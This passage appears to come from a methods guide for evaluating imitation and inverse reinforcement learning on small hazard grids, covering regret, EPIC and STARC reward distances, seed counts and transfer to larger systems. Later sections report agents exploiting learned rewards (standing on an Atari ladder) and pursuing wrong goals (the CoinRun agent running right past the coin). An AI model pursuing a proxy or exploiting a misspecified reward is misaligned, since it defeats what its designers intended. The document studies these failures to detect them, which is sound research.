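DERAIL's scores are for software from 2020 and earlier. The imitation library was still a prototype then, and its first stable version came out in October 2023, according to its *Release Notes*. Its GAIL code still uses −log(1 − D), so the bias towards long episodes remains, but the library now stops with an error by default if someone trains GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. LavaCrossing would trigger this error because its episodes end when the agent reaches lava or the goal. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from single moves.

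Users can switch the check off. According to the documentation, this is acceptable for studying the bias itself, as EarlyTerm does, and for testing that the code runs. The documentation also allows it when the rule for ending an episode is trivial and the task is complex, as long as the researcher discloses that the check is off. For example, an episode might end if the robot falls over, while the task is to solve a Rubik's cube. A hazard test doesn't qualify, because the ending is a large part of what the learner has to get right.

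seals, a companion library of test environments, contains adapted versions of standard benchmarks without clues such as informative episode endings. All nine DERAIL tasks are still in it, as seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* lists. Neither library changes often. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dated the latest change to seals to September 2023 and the latest change to imitation to January 2025. An experimenter should therefore record the version used and rerun the relevant diagnostic tasks, instead of relying on the 2020 scores.

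### Controls for a hazard test

Five controls catch most of these problems, and on a small grid they take little time:

1. Train an agent directly on the intended reward, with the same layouts and reinforcement learning settings. If it fails, the imitation method isn't the only problem. imitation has a debugging switch, `debug_use_ground_truth`, that does this inside the adversarial training code. In DERAIL's sorting task, even agents trained on the true reward fell short of the expert in some runs.

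2. Use perfect demonstrations before faulty ones. If the learner accepts occupancies, give it exact ones, which also rules out a shortage of data.

3. Include a random policy and a behavioural clone, and for adversarial methods a learner whose discriminator always outputs 0.5. If the full method does no better than that last learner, its success may owe nothing to the demonstrations.

4. Compare two implementations, preferably with different reward formulas. An older version of Tianshou, another reinforcement learning library, computes the same −log(1 − D) as imitation, so agreement between those two wouldn't rule out termination bias.

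5. Report the result of every seed, including the runs that failed.

The Cliff World example in the imitation library's *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows why exact occupancies are useful. The grid is four cells by seven, episodes last 40 steps, and a wind sometimes pushes the agent upwards. When the learned reward had to be a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, the policy averaged a return of 116, against the demonstrator's 325. When a small neural network represented the reward instead, the policy learned from the same occupancies reached 325. Since the data were exact in both cases, the first learner failed because it couldn't represent a suitable reward, and more demonstrations wouldn't have helped.

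The settings that pass with perfect demonstrations may not be the best ones for faulty demonstrations, though. Orsini and colleagues found that, with absorbing states in place, the log-odds reward did best on demonstrations from trained programs, while −log(1 − D) did best on demonstrations from people. The experimenter should therefore compare the reward formulas again after adding faults, using grids set aside for this purpose and not the held-out ones.

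The scores also need a suitable scale when the demonstrator is faulty. On the short-detour grid with h = 1, a coin toss between the two routes returns 3.5, a demonstrator who crosses 27% of the time returns 3.73, and the best policy returns 4. If the coin toss scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, a learner that always takes the safe route scores 2.2. If the best policy scores 1 instead, that learner scores 1 and the demonstrator scores 0.46. This second scale is easier to read and shows how much room for improvement the demonstrations left.

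Average returns can hide the failures that matter most. If hazards end the episode and three of 15 runs hit one on the first move while the rest take the safe route, the mean return is 2.8, the same as if all 15 runs were safe but wasted 1.2 moves on average. In the EarlyTerm tasks, the method that learns from comparisons kept its random starting reward throughout training, and some runs matched the expert by luck while others did no better than random. Fifteen seeds are a reasonable minimum for detecting such failures. If a fifth of runs fail, five seeds will show no failures 33% of the time, and 15 seeds about 4% of the time.

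## Measuring whether the intended reward was recovered

A learner can pass every test on the grid it learned from and still have a badly wrong reward. Suppose the true hazard penalty is h = 100 and every demonstration takes the safe route on the short-detour grid. Those routes show only that h is above 2/3, so a learner could settle on h = 1. It would still take the safe route on the short-detour grid, but on the long-detour grid it would take the short route, which returns 3 under the learned reward versus 2 for the detour. Under the intended reward, the short route returns 6 − 300 = −294 and the detour still returns 2, so the regret is 296.

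| Measure | Result for this learner |
|---|---|
| Match to the demonstrations | Perfect |
| Return on the short-detour grid | 4, the maximum |
| Hazard entries on the short-detour grid | 0 |
| Regret with the hazards moved to the top row | 0 |
| Regret on the long-detour grid | 296 |
| EPIC distance between the two rewards (explained below) | 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

If avoiding k hazards takes d extra moves, this learner crosses them whenever d is greater than k, but crossing is correct only when d is greater than 100k. A held-out grid therefore reveals the error only if d is between those limits, where the learner's regret is 100k − d. Adding new layouts with three hazards and a two-move detour would not reveal it, because the learner correctly takes the detour in all of them.

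### Behaviour on the training grid

The weakest measure is how closely the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrations. One version is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the demonstrator's action probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With faulty demonstrations, a closer match can mean worse behaviour. If h = 1 and the demonstrator takes the short route 27% of the time, a clone has a distance of 0 at the start and a regret of 0.27, while a learner that always takes the safe route has a distance of 0.27 and no regret.

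Return under the intended reward doesn't have this problem, but it only measures the policy in one environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B still goes to A, so it earns the maximum return. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

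The hazard-entry rate is easy to understand, and the experimenter can compute it without knowing h. But it doesn't measure what the agent gives up to stay safe, so an agent that never leaves the start gets a perfect score. It can also rank learners in the wrong order. With h = 1, the best policy on the long-detour grid enters three hazards per episode. A learner that infers h = 5 enters none, so it scores better than the best policy despite having a regret of 1. The rate is informative only alongside the regret, or at least the share of episodes that reach the goal.

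### Retraining on the learned reward

In a stronger test, the experimenter freezes the learned reward, discards the policy trained with it, produces a new policy from the reward alone on held-out grids, and scores that policy under the intended reward. On small grids, value iteration can find the best policy for the learned reward exactly.

Discarding the old policy matters because that policy may do well only in the places its own training visited. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a grid with two rooms joined by a small doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The learners inferred rewards from comparisons between pairs of routes rather than from demonstrations. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outside room, and the reward networks sometimes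 gave high rewards there by accident. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Because the accidental high rewards differ between networks, averaging five networks shrank them, and every new policy then did at least as well as its original.

In experiments with a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues found that training the original policy more between rounds of comparisons improved it but made the retrained policies worse. They suspect that the later comparisons showed almost only good running, so the learned reward gave little guidance to a policy that could not yet run well.

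AIRL is meant to produce a reward that remains usable after training, but it can fail in the same way. In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues found that the policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished AIRL reward averaged −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 when the wall was moved. Fu and colleagues had reported −8.82 for their own version of the moved-wall test, so whether AIRL's reward transfers seems to depend on the implementation or its settings.

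The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that repaired rewards produced near-optimal policies from new random seeds in three simulated tasks. In one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The paper suggests keeping to the original training length, which is sensible for someone who needs a working policy. But a test of the reward should also include longer runs, because they can expose errors that don't appear in short ones.

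### A wrong reward or a weak policy

A retrained agent may walk into lava because its policy is poor, even if the recovered reward is correct. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the true reward, without demonstrations, in 5-by-5 grids with one lava cell and one goal. The agents earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering lava and 0 if fifty steps ran out. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, a standard deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, entered lava in layouts it had not seen.

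Averaging nine separately trained networks reduced these failures, as did a classifier that blocked moves it predicted would be catastrophic. But with more than 100 training layouts, agents using the classifier solved fewer new layouts than agents without it, possibly because it blocked safe moves. This trade-off is visible because Kenton and colleagues report the share of layouts solved separately from the share that ended in lava, and treat running out of time as an acceptable failure.

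An imitation learner with a perfect reward and the same kind of network would presumably enter lava as well. On the long-detour grid with h = 100, a policy that crosses in 5% of runs has an average regret of 0.05 × 296 = 14.8, even if its reward is exactly right. Two controls separate the causes:

- Solve each held-out grid exactly for the learned reward. If the exact solution has no regret but the trained policy does, the policy training is at fault. If the exact solution crosses the hazards too, the reward is wrong.
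- Use the control from the previous section, an agent trained directly on the intended reward. Its regret shows how much the training method loses without any error in the reward.

A weak policy can also hide a wrong reward. A network trained only on short detours may still go round the hazards on the long-detour grid because it learned to do so in training, even though its reward, with h = 1, favours crossing them. Its regret on that grid is then zero, and only solving the grid exactly for that reward reveals the mistake.

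### Comparing the reward functions themselves

The experimenter wrote the intended reward and can subtract its table from the learned one, but *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the difference doesn't show whether the intended reward was recovered. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its table greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. If a reward's values are tiny, reversing their signs reverses the ranking while barely changing the table. Shaping can also change individual entries without affecting any choice.

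Reward error also depends on how states and actions are weighted. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports policy regret in the new environment separately from reward error in the original one. It calculates reward error as a weighted sum of squared differences over states and actions. If only those on the safe route have nonzero weight in the short-detour grid, the hazards have zero weight, so rewards with h = 1 and h = 100 both have zero error.

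EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the method of Gleave and colleagues, first removes shaping. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states drawn independently at random and A is a random action. Without discounting, this means adding the average reward for leaving the new cell, then subtracting the average for leaving the old cell and the average over all moves. A potential changes the first two averages by exactly enough to cancel its effect on R.

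The shaped reward from the section on layouts, which has a potential of 1 on each hazard and h = 1, makes a good test. Entering the first hazard from the start gives −1, like an ordinary move, and moving on to the next hazard gives −2. Let S and S′ be equally likely to be any of the ten cells, including pairs that no single move connects, which EPIC allows. The average reward is then −1 for leaving a hazard, 0 for leaving a free cell and −0.3 over all moves. The two entries become

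−1 + (−1) − 0 − (−0.3) = −1.7 and −2 + (−1) − (−1) − (−0.3) = −1.7.

An ordinary move between free cells becomes −0.7, so the hazard penalty of 1 is visible again. The unshaped reward gives the same three numbers.

The second step removes scale. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2). The distance is 0 if one corrected reward is a positive multiple of the other and 1 if they are exact opposites. The table compares rewards on the short-detour grid, with every pair of cells equally likely, and also lists the regret of planning with the learned reward.

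| True h | Learned h | EPIC distance | Regret, short-detour grid | Regret, long-detour grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | 296 |

The distance identifies the dangerous learner even without finding the layout where it fails. But a small distance doesn't guarantee the right route, as the first row shows, and a smaller distance doesn't always mean a smaller regret. With h = 1 and the hazards in the top row, the reward that penalises position has a distance of 0.12 and a regret of 5, while the reward with h = 5 has a distance of 0.21 and no regret.

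Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance ÷ (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the intended reward, and K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions that the best policies make. As the distance shrinks to zero, so does the regret, even if the movement rules change. The bound is far too loose to use as an estimate, however. For the first row of the table with γ = 0.99, K is 400 and the bound is over 100,000, while the actual regret is about 0.9.

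Coverage is the main weakness in practice. If the transitions come only from the safe route, they include no hazards, and the distance between h = 1 and h = 100 is 0. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true one except that it assigns a higher reward to a spot behind the maze wall than to the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 over random movement and 0.00005 over an expert's movement, but 0.397 over a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often. Policies trained on Mirage failed badly. For a hazard grid, the transitions should cover every type of tile and all the held-out layouts.

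A large distance can also be harmless in a particular grid. In their three-by-three example, two rewards at a distance of 0.27 have the same best policy if moves always succeed. If the agent can slip, a longer route around a cliff is best under only one of the rewards.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) adjusts for the movement rules too. If a move leads to one of two tiles with equal probability, rewards of −1 and −3 for the two outcomes have the same effect on behaviour as −2 for both. EPIC treats these as different rewards, while STARC replaces each with its average. One version also removes shaping by using V(s), the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as moving at random:

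c(s, a) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

STARC then divides the corrected reward by its overall size and measures its distance from the other reward, which is corrected and scaled in the same way. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank every policy in the same order in that environment. This is a stricter condition than the two rewards agreeing on the best policy. On the short-detour grid, the learner with h = 1 scores the short route at 3 and a safe route that wastes two moves at 2. With h = 100 the order is reversed, so STARC detects the error even though the learner's regret on this grid is zero.

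Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. The worst case covers every switch to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as the old one, not only a switch to the policy it ranks highest. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with a comparable STARC distance.

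STARC uses the movement rules, so a distance of zero on a grid without slipping does not imply a distance of zero on a slippery one. The experimenter should use the rules of the test grid. On a small grid, the experimenter can compute the distance exactly, whereas estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards whose true distance was 0, although their method still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

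### Inspecting and questioning a learned reward

Computing a distance requires knowing the intended reward, and a single number doesn't explain what went wrong. Inspecting the learned reward can help explain it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell studied the network that didn't distinguish reaching a goal from the goal disappearing. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the output depends on each pixel. The environment's own rule needs the image before a move to locate the goal, but the network responded mainly to the image after it. This suggested that the output depended only on whether a goal was visible. The researchers tested this with handmade images. When they removed the goal entirely, the output was close to 1 instead of 0, and when they added many goals, it was strongly negative.

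Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals. The error in the learned reward would become serious if some object could remove all the goals, because the agent would then be rewarded for using it. Inspecting the learned reward showed which inputs it depended on, but the researchers still had to train policies to find out whether the error mattered.

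On a hazard grid, the simplest edit to the input changes only one tile, from free to hazard. After the experimenter removes any shaping and rescales the reward so that each move has a reward of −1, the change in reward is the learned hazard penalty h. Repeating the edit in other cells shows whether the penalty depends on the hazard itself or on its position.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, replace inspection with a short exam, which they compare to a driving test. They call a robot aligned if its loss from any starting state, under the human's reward, is no more than a chosen amount. In one of their grids, the goal is worth 50, ordinary cells −1 and water −50. Two questions are enough to verify any robot there: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water. Each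 answer rules out all the reward weights on one side of a boundary, and together they leave only rewards whose best policies are also best for the human.

The running example works the same way if the rewards for moves and the goal are fixed. If the true h is 1, a learner should prefer the safe route on the short-detour grid and the short route on the long-detour grid. Making both choices shows that its h is between 2/3 and 4/3. If the true h is 100, the learner should take the detour on the long-detour grid too, and a learner with h = 1 gets this wrong. Passing would show only that h is above 4/3, which isn't enough to ensure the right choice on a grid where avoiding a single hazard takes two extra moves.

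The proof assumes that the robot plans perfectly and that its reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the human. Exact verification becomes impossible if the tester can only ask which action the robot would take. For example, the learner with h = 1 correctly answers "up" when asked for its first move on the short-detour grid, but a robot with no preferences could give the same answer by chance. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can use two environments to verify a robot across every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be free to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it.

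*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes REVEALE, a system that has the agent explain its reward at a particular state. The agent gives the reward and the contribution of each feature, such as surface type and location. If the explanation seems wrong, the tester corrects it or picks the better of two alternatives, and the agent updates its reward.

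One of their tasks has the same ambiguity as the position-based reward, because water stays in fixed cells during training but is scattered elsewhere in the tests. An earlier method that learns from ranked routes often penalised the location instead of the water, and its average loss in new layouts was 6.33. Feedback on explanations reduced the loss to 2.00, the same as the best policy's. For simple weighted-sum rewards, adding more routes of the same kind stopped improving accuracy on new layouts after 128 routes.

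In a grid where lava appeared only at test time, explanations that gave a feature's strength but not its sign left the loss at 5.50, while signed explanations reduced it to the optimum of 2.50. The demonstrated routes contained no information about lava, so all of this improvement came from the tester. Mahmud and colleagues prove that, for a weighted-sum reward, one exact signed explanation from the tester reveals every weight. A grid test should therefore use questions that ask for explanations to examine a finished reward, and count any answers fed back to the learner as information beyond the demonstrations.

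### Checking whether the data could determine the reward

A measure of success is meaningful only if the demonstrations could have determined the reward. *Gridworld navigation*, a simulation from the documentation of the reward-estimation library econirl, illustrates the problem on an 8-by-8 grid. The reward has three weights: a penalty for each step, a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for distance from it. Five hundred simulated agents start in the same corner and move for 20 periods, and the study has three replications. The table gives the average total variation distance between the estimated and true choice probabilities.

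| Method | Distance from true choices |
|---|---|
| NFXP (a method from economics) | 0.0004 |
| CCP (a method from economics) | 0.0081 |
| GLADIUS | 0.2208 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.3632 |
| The same with a neural network | 0.3986 |
| AIRL | 0.6152 |

Two methods reproduce the choices almost perfectly, but econirl does not report their weights or their regret in other environments, on the grounds that the data identify only one of the three directions in which the reward can vary. The step and distance penalties are the same for every action in a cell, so they cancel when an agent compares its actions' immediate rewards. Maximum causal entropy IRL could drift along the two unidentified directions, and its policy collapsed in one of the three replications.

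This check is a useful warning, but it leaves out later rewards. In this grid, the step penalty affects choices in the same way as a larger bonus for reaching the goal, so no amount of data can separate the two weights. The difference would matter in a layout with a second exit that carries no bonus, because only the step penalty would give an agent a reason to use that exit. The distance penalty varies from cell to cell, so it should leave at least some evidence in where agents go.

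If demonstrations in one environment can't determine the reward, the learner can ask for demonstrations in others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for choosing those environments. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

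On the two-route grids with β = 1, one recording's information about h is 9 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the short route and 9 is the square of the number of hazards. If h = 2, p is 1.8% on the short-detour grid and 12% on the long-detour grid. The information is 0.16 and 0.94 respectively, so one recording from the long-detour grid gives about as much information as six from the short-detour grid. If h = 100, the information is practically zero on both grids, and the learner would need a detour of roughly 300 moves to learn much about h.

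The paper measures success by the largest loss across a set of environments. In a test on 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 recorded routes to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. The demonstrator chooses noisily, so in an open maze of this kind it wanders at random, which shows that no cell it can reach is better than any other.

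Another experiment used ten small random environments that differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the mean largest loss over 20 runs, with standard errors of 0.004 or less.

| Method | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively from the start | 0.126 |
| IRL, cycling through the environments | 0.196 |
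| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.244 |
| GAIL, one environment | 0.961 |

IRL with a single environment did worse than cloning, so inferring a reward helped here only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing the environments can't remove every error either. The paper proves that further demonstrations can't reduce part of the loss in a new environment if that environment depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available ones reveal. The method also assumes known features, a known noise level and environments small enough to solve exactly.

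### How many layouts, seeds and demonstration sets

Grid-world results vary with the layout, the demonstrations recorded and the random seed used in training. Varying only one of these across runs underestimates the uncertainty.

The number of layouts depends on the failure rate the experimenter wants to rule out. If a learner passes all of n randomly drawn layouts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n:

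| Result | 95% limit or interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 layouts | up to 26% |
| 0 failures in 100 layouts | up to 3% |
| 0 failures in 300 layouts | up to 1% |
| 10 failures in 100 layouts | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 100 failures in 1,000 layouts | 8.3% to 12.0% |

Rare failures can dominate the average. If a learner fails in 1% of layouts with a regret of 296 each time, its mean regret is 2.96, but a test with 50 layouts has a 61% chance of including no failures. These limits also apply only to layouts like those in the sample. The learner with h = 1 fails only where the detour has more extra moves than the direct route has hazards, so the experimenter should include enough layouts of that kind and report their results separately.

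Demonstration sets and seeds need a nested design, with several seeds for each demonstration set. For each practice budget on their running robot, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, then reported 90% confidence intervals. Those 50 runs aren't independent tests of the reward-learning method, because policies trained on the same bad reward tend to fail together. Suppose differences between rewards and differences between training runs each have a variance of 1. The variance of the overall mean is then 1/10 + 1/50 = 0.12. Treating all 50 runs as independent would give 2/50 = 0.04, making the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.7. Doubling the number of learned rewards halves the variance to 0.06, but doubling the number of policies per reward only reduces it to 0.11.

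Extra effort should therefore go first into generating new demonstration sets. Mahmud and colleagues generated new data for each of their 60 seeds. Three replications are too few to estimate the failure rate well. One collapse in three, as in the econirl simulation, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 91%. Even with no failures in twenty demonstration sets, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

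For a claim that a learner recovers the hazard penalty on small grids, reasonable minimums are 20 demonstration sets and 300 held-out layouts, or 6,000 grids to solve exactly. If a neural network has to learn the policy, each reward also needs about five training seeds. The experimenter can get an approximate 95% interval for the mean regret by repeatedly resampling whole demonstration sets and whole layouts, recalculating the mean each time, and taking the middle 95% of those means.

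## How far a result on a grid carries over to larger systems

A test with 300 held-out layouts can support a claim about small hazard grids. It may also be evidence about a household robot or a language model, depending on the claim. A toy experiment can refute a general statement, show that a type of failure exists, or be the basis for a prediction about other systems. These uses require very different degrees of similarity between the grid and the larger system.

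### What each kind of claim needs

The learner that settled on h = 1 when the true penalty was 100 refutes the claim that any learner which reproduces its demonstrations perfectly has recovered the intended reward. Real robots don't operate on ten-cell grids, but the counterexample still holds because the claim covers every learner. Anyone defending the claim would have to narrow it or find an error in the arithmetic.

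To demonstrate a mechanism, an experimenter has to train a learner and find that it picks up the fault. The position-based reward in the running example doesn't qualify, because it was written by hand. The experimenter also has to rule out an accidental result. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in small environments, rests one of its claims on a single case in FrozenLake, a standard small grid. The study reran that case with 50 seeds, with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, and with two learning algorithms. It acknowledges that one case is still not a survey after these checks, and that small environments are a real limitation for claims about deep reinforcement learning.

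Predictions are much harder to support, even from one grid to another. A learner whose hazard penalty is large enough to make it take the safe route on the short-detour grid might still cross the hazard or avoid it on the long-detour grid. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives the general rule that an observer can rule out a decision in a new environment only if a single alternative is better under every internal model that fits the observed behaviour.

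A more realistic environment helps with prediction but makes the right answer harder to compute. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets two conditions for an environment meant for theoretical analysis: it should model the phenomenon reasonably accurately, and experts should be able to find strategies for each goal and prove them near-optimal. The real world fails the second condition. The rules of chess meet the first as a model of chess, but not as a model of medieval war. By the same standard, a hazard grid is a good model of how little a detour around a hazard shows about the hazard's severity, but it does not model a kitchen well.

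### A counterexample with three states

Designers often reward useful steps on the way to a goal, but a learned reward that does the same can be harmful, even though it might seem to encourage the agent to do the task as a person would. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an environment smaller than the short-detour grid.

| State | True reward per step | Where the agent can go |
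|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental goal, which works with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal (a means) | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal (an end in itself) | M, a large number | Back to the common state |

The agent should maximise its average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy always tries to move on. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and the agent earns a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step.

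If the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 for the instrumental goal, staying at that goal earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns 105 ÷ 102 = 1.03 per step. The agent therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for that state has the same effect.

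The mistake can come from a standard way of learning rewards, in which a person compares two short recordings and the learner assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues model a person who also considers where each recording ends. Such a person rates the instrumental goal highly because it is one step from the terminal goal, even though it is unpleasant in itself. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a long-run value of 97 and the terminal goal has a value of 99.

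They prove that if each comparison is between single moves from the same state, and the comparisons together link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals this long-run value, up to a constant. The learner then assigns a reward of 97 to a state whose true reward is −1. With these numbers, even a reward that is 98% true reward and 2% long-run value makes the two policies score equally, and with slightly more long-run value the agent prefers to stay. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves that state.

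The theorem about slight confusion applies only to this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They leave a general theorem to future work and say their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

Marklund and colleagues' evidence from larger systems comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. It can collect the reward for finishing the level only once, because finishing ends the game, but it can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The trained agent stayed there because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to the goal. In Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth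 under a suspect's window. Marklund and colleagues attributed part of this behaviour to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

The 2018 Atari study makes the mechanism more plausible, but it found persistent exploitation of the learned reward only when the researchers stopped collecting human feedback. While people kept comparing new recordings, they could correct the reward. The study therefore refutes the idea that rewarding the means to a goal is always harmless, but it doesn't show how often the problem would persist under continued supervision.

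### Copied movements in MAGICAL

Grid examples suggest that an imitation learner may tie its behaviour to positions rather than objects. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* tests this in a two-dimensional world where a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. People recorded the demonstrations from the same starting arrangement. Each of the eight tasks has test variants that change one thing, such as the blocks' colours or the whole layout. All episodes of a task have the same length, which rules out termination bias.

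The learners took images as input and trained on ten demonstrations per task, with five seeds. A score of 0 means the learner did no better than a robot that stands still, and 1 means it did as well as a perfect demonstrator. The table gives the average scores over all tasks from *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*.

| Test | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
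| Everything shifted or turned slightly, by up to 5% of the possible range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

On new layouts, scores fell close to zero on all but the two simplest tasks. In one task, the robot drove along much the same forward arc wherever it started. The learner failed in the same way as the clone that stores its actions cell by cell, even though it used a neural network and learned from human demonstrations.

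A grid test would not have predicted the order of the other rows. Colour changes hurt performance more than shape changes, and some robots froze or drove the wrong way when an object had an unfamiliar colour. Training on several tasks at once lowered GAIL's score to 0.16 on new layouts and 0.37 on the original arrangement, though one might expect it to help.

MAGICAL also does not show what the learners had inferred. A robot that repeats a demonstrated arc may have no goal at all, and the experiment scored the trained policies without using GAIL's learned reward to retrain them in the new layouts. The results are good evidence that the learners copied the demonstrations, but weaker evidence that they acquired a wrong goal.

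### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. Their agents learned directly from the intended reward, without demonstrations. In CoinRun, an arcade-style game with automatically generated levels, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places.

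The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin on the way. This happened because "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour in every training level. A faulty demonstrator or a lack of practice doesn't explain it, since the reward was correct and the levels varied widely.

Langosco and colleagues then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, to find out what it was pursuing. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. One training run had thus produced two different wrong goals, and someone who inspected only the value estimates would have wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour.

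They also used a 20-by-20 grid to check their definition of a wrong goal. The method compares whether a route is better explained by an agent heading for some cell or by a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is directly ahead. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for scripted routes to the goal's old location and 0.07 for routes that wandered at random until they met a memorised path. A similar calculation on a hazard grid could help distinguish a learner with the wrong reward from one that only repeats movements. The researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

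In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour at test time. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid worlds in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests, and varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from a likely substitute. In two of the grids, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The same failure therefore appears in CoinRun and in all three grids, but the amount of variety needed to prevent it differs about tenfold between grids of similar size.

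The running example shows why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose 1% of the training layouts have the hazards in the top row and the rest are short-detour grids. A policy that penalises position loses 5 in those layouts and nothing elsewhere, so its average regret is 0.05. Training that stops within 0.05 of the best average return can therefore end with this policy. At 10%, the average regret is 0.5, which is much easier to detect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Neither result shows that this will always happen.

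Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to prevent the failure by continuing to train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. When 1% of levels separated the goals, every version of this method avoided the failure in the grid where the cheese is usually in the corner. The method did less well in the chest grid when the program had to estimate regret from the agent's own best attempts. An imitation learner can't use the method directly, because the method needs a reliable reward in the unusual levels that separate the goals.

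### Games that became easier

An agent that fails in a changed environment may just be facing a harder problem. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed this possibility by making games easier. They altered the memory of running Atari games, for example to stop the traffic in a road-crossing game or remove the enemies from a climbing game. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of one original game, using its score as the reward.

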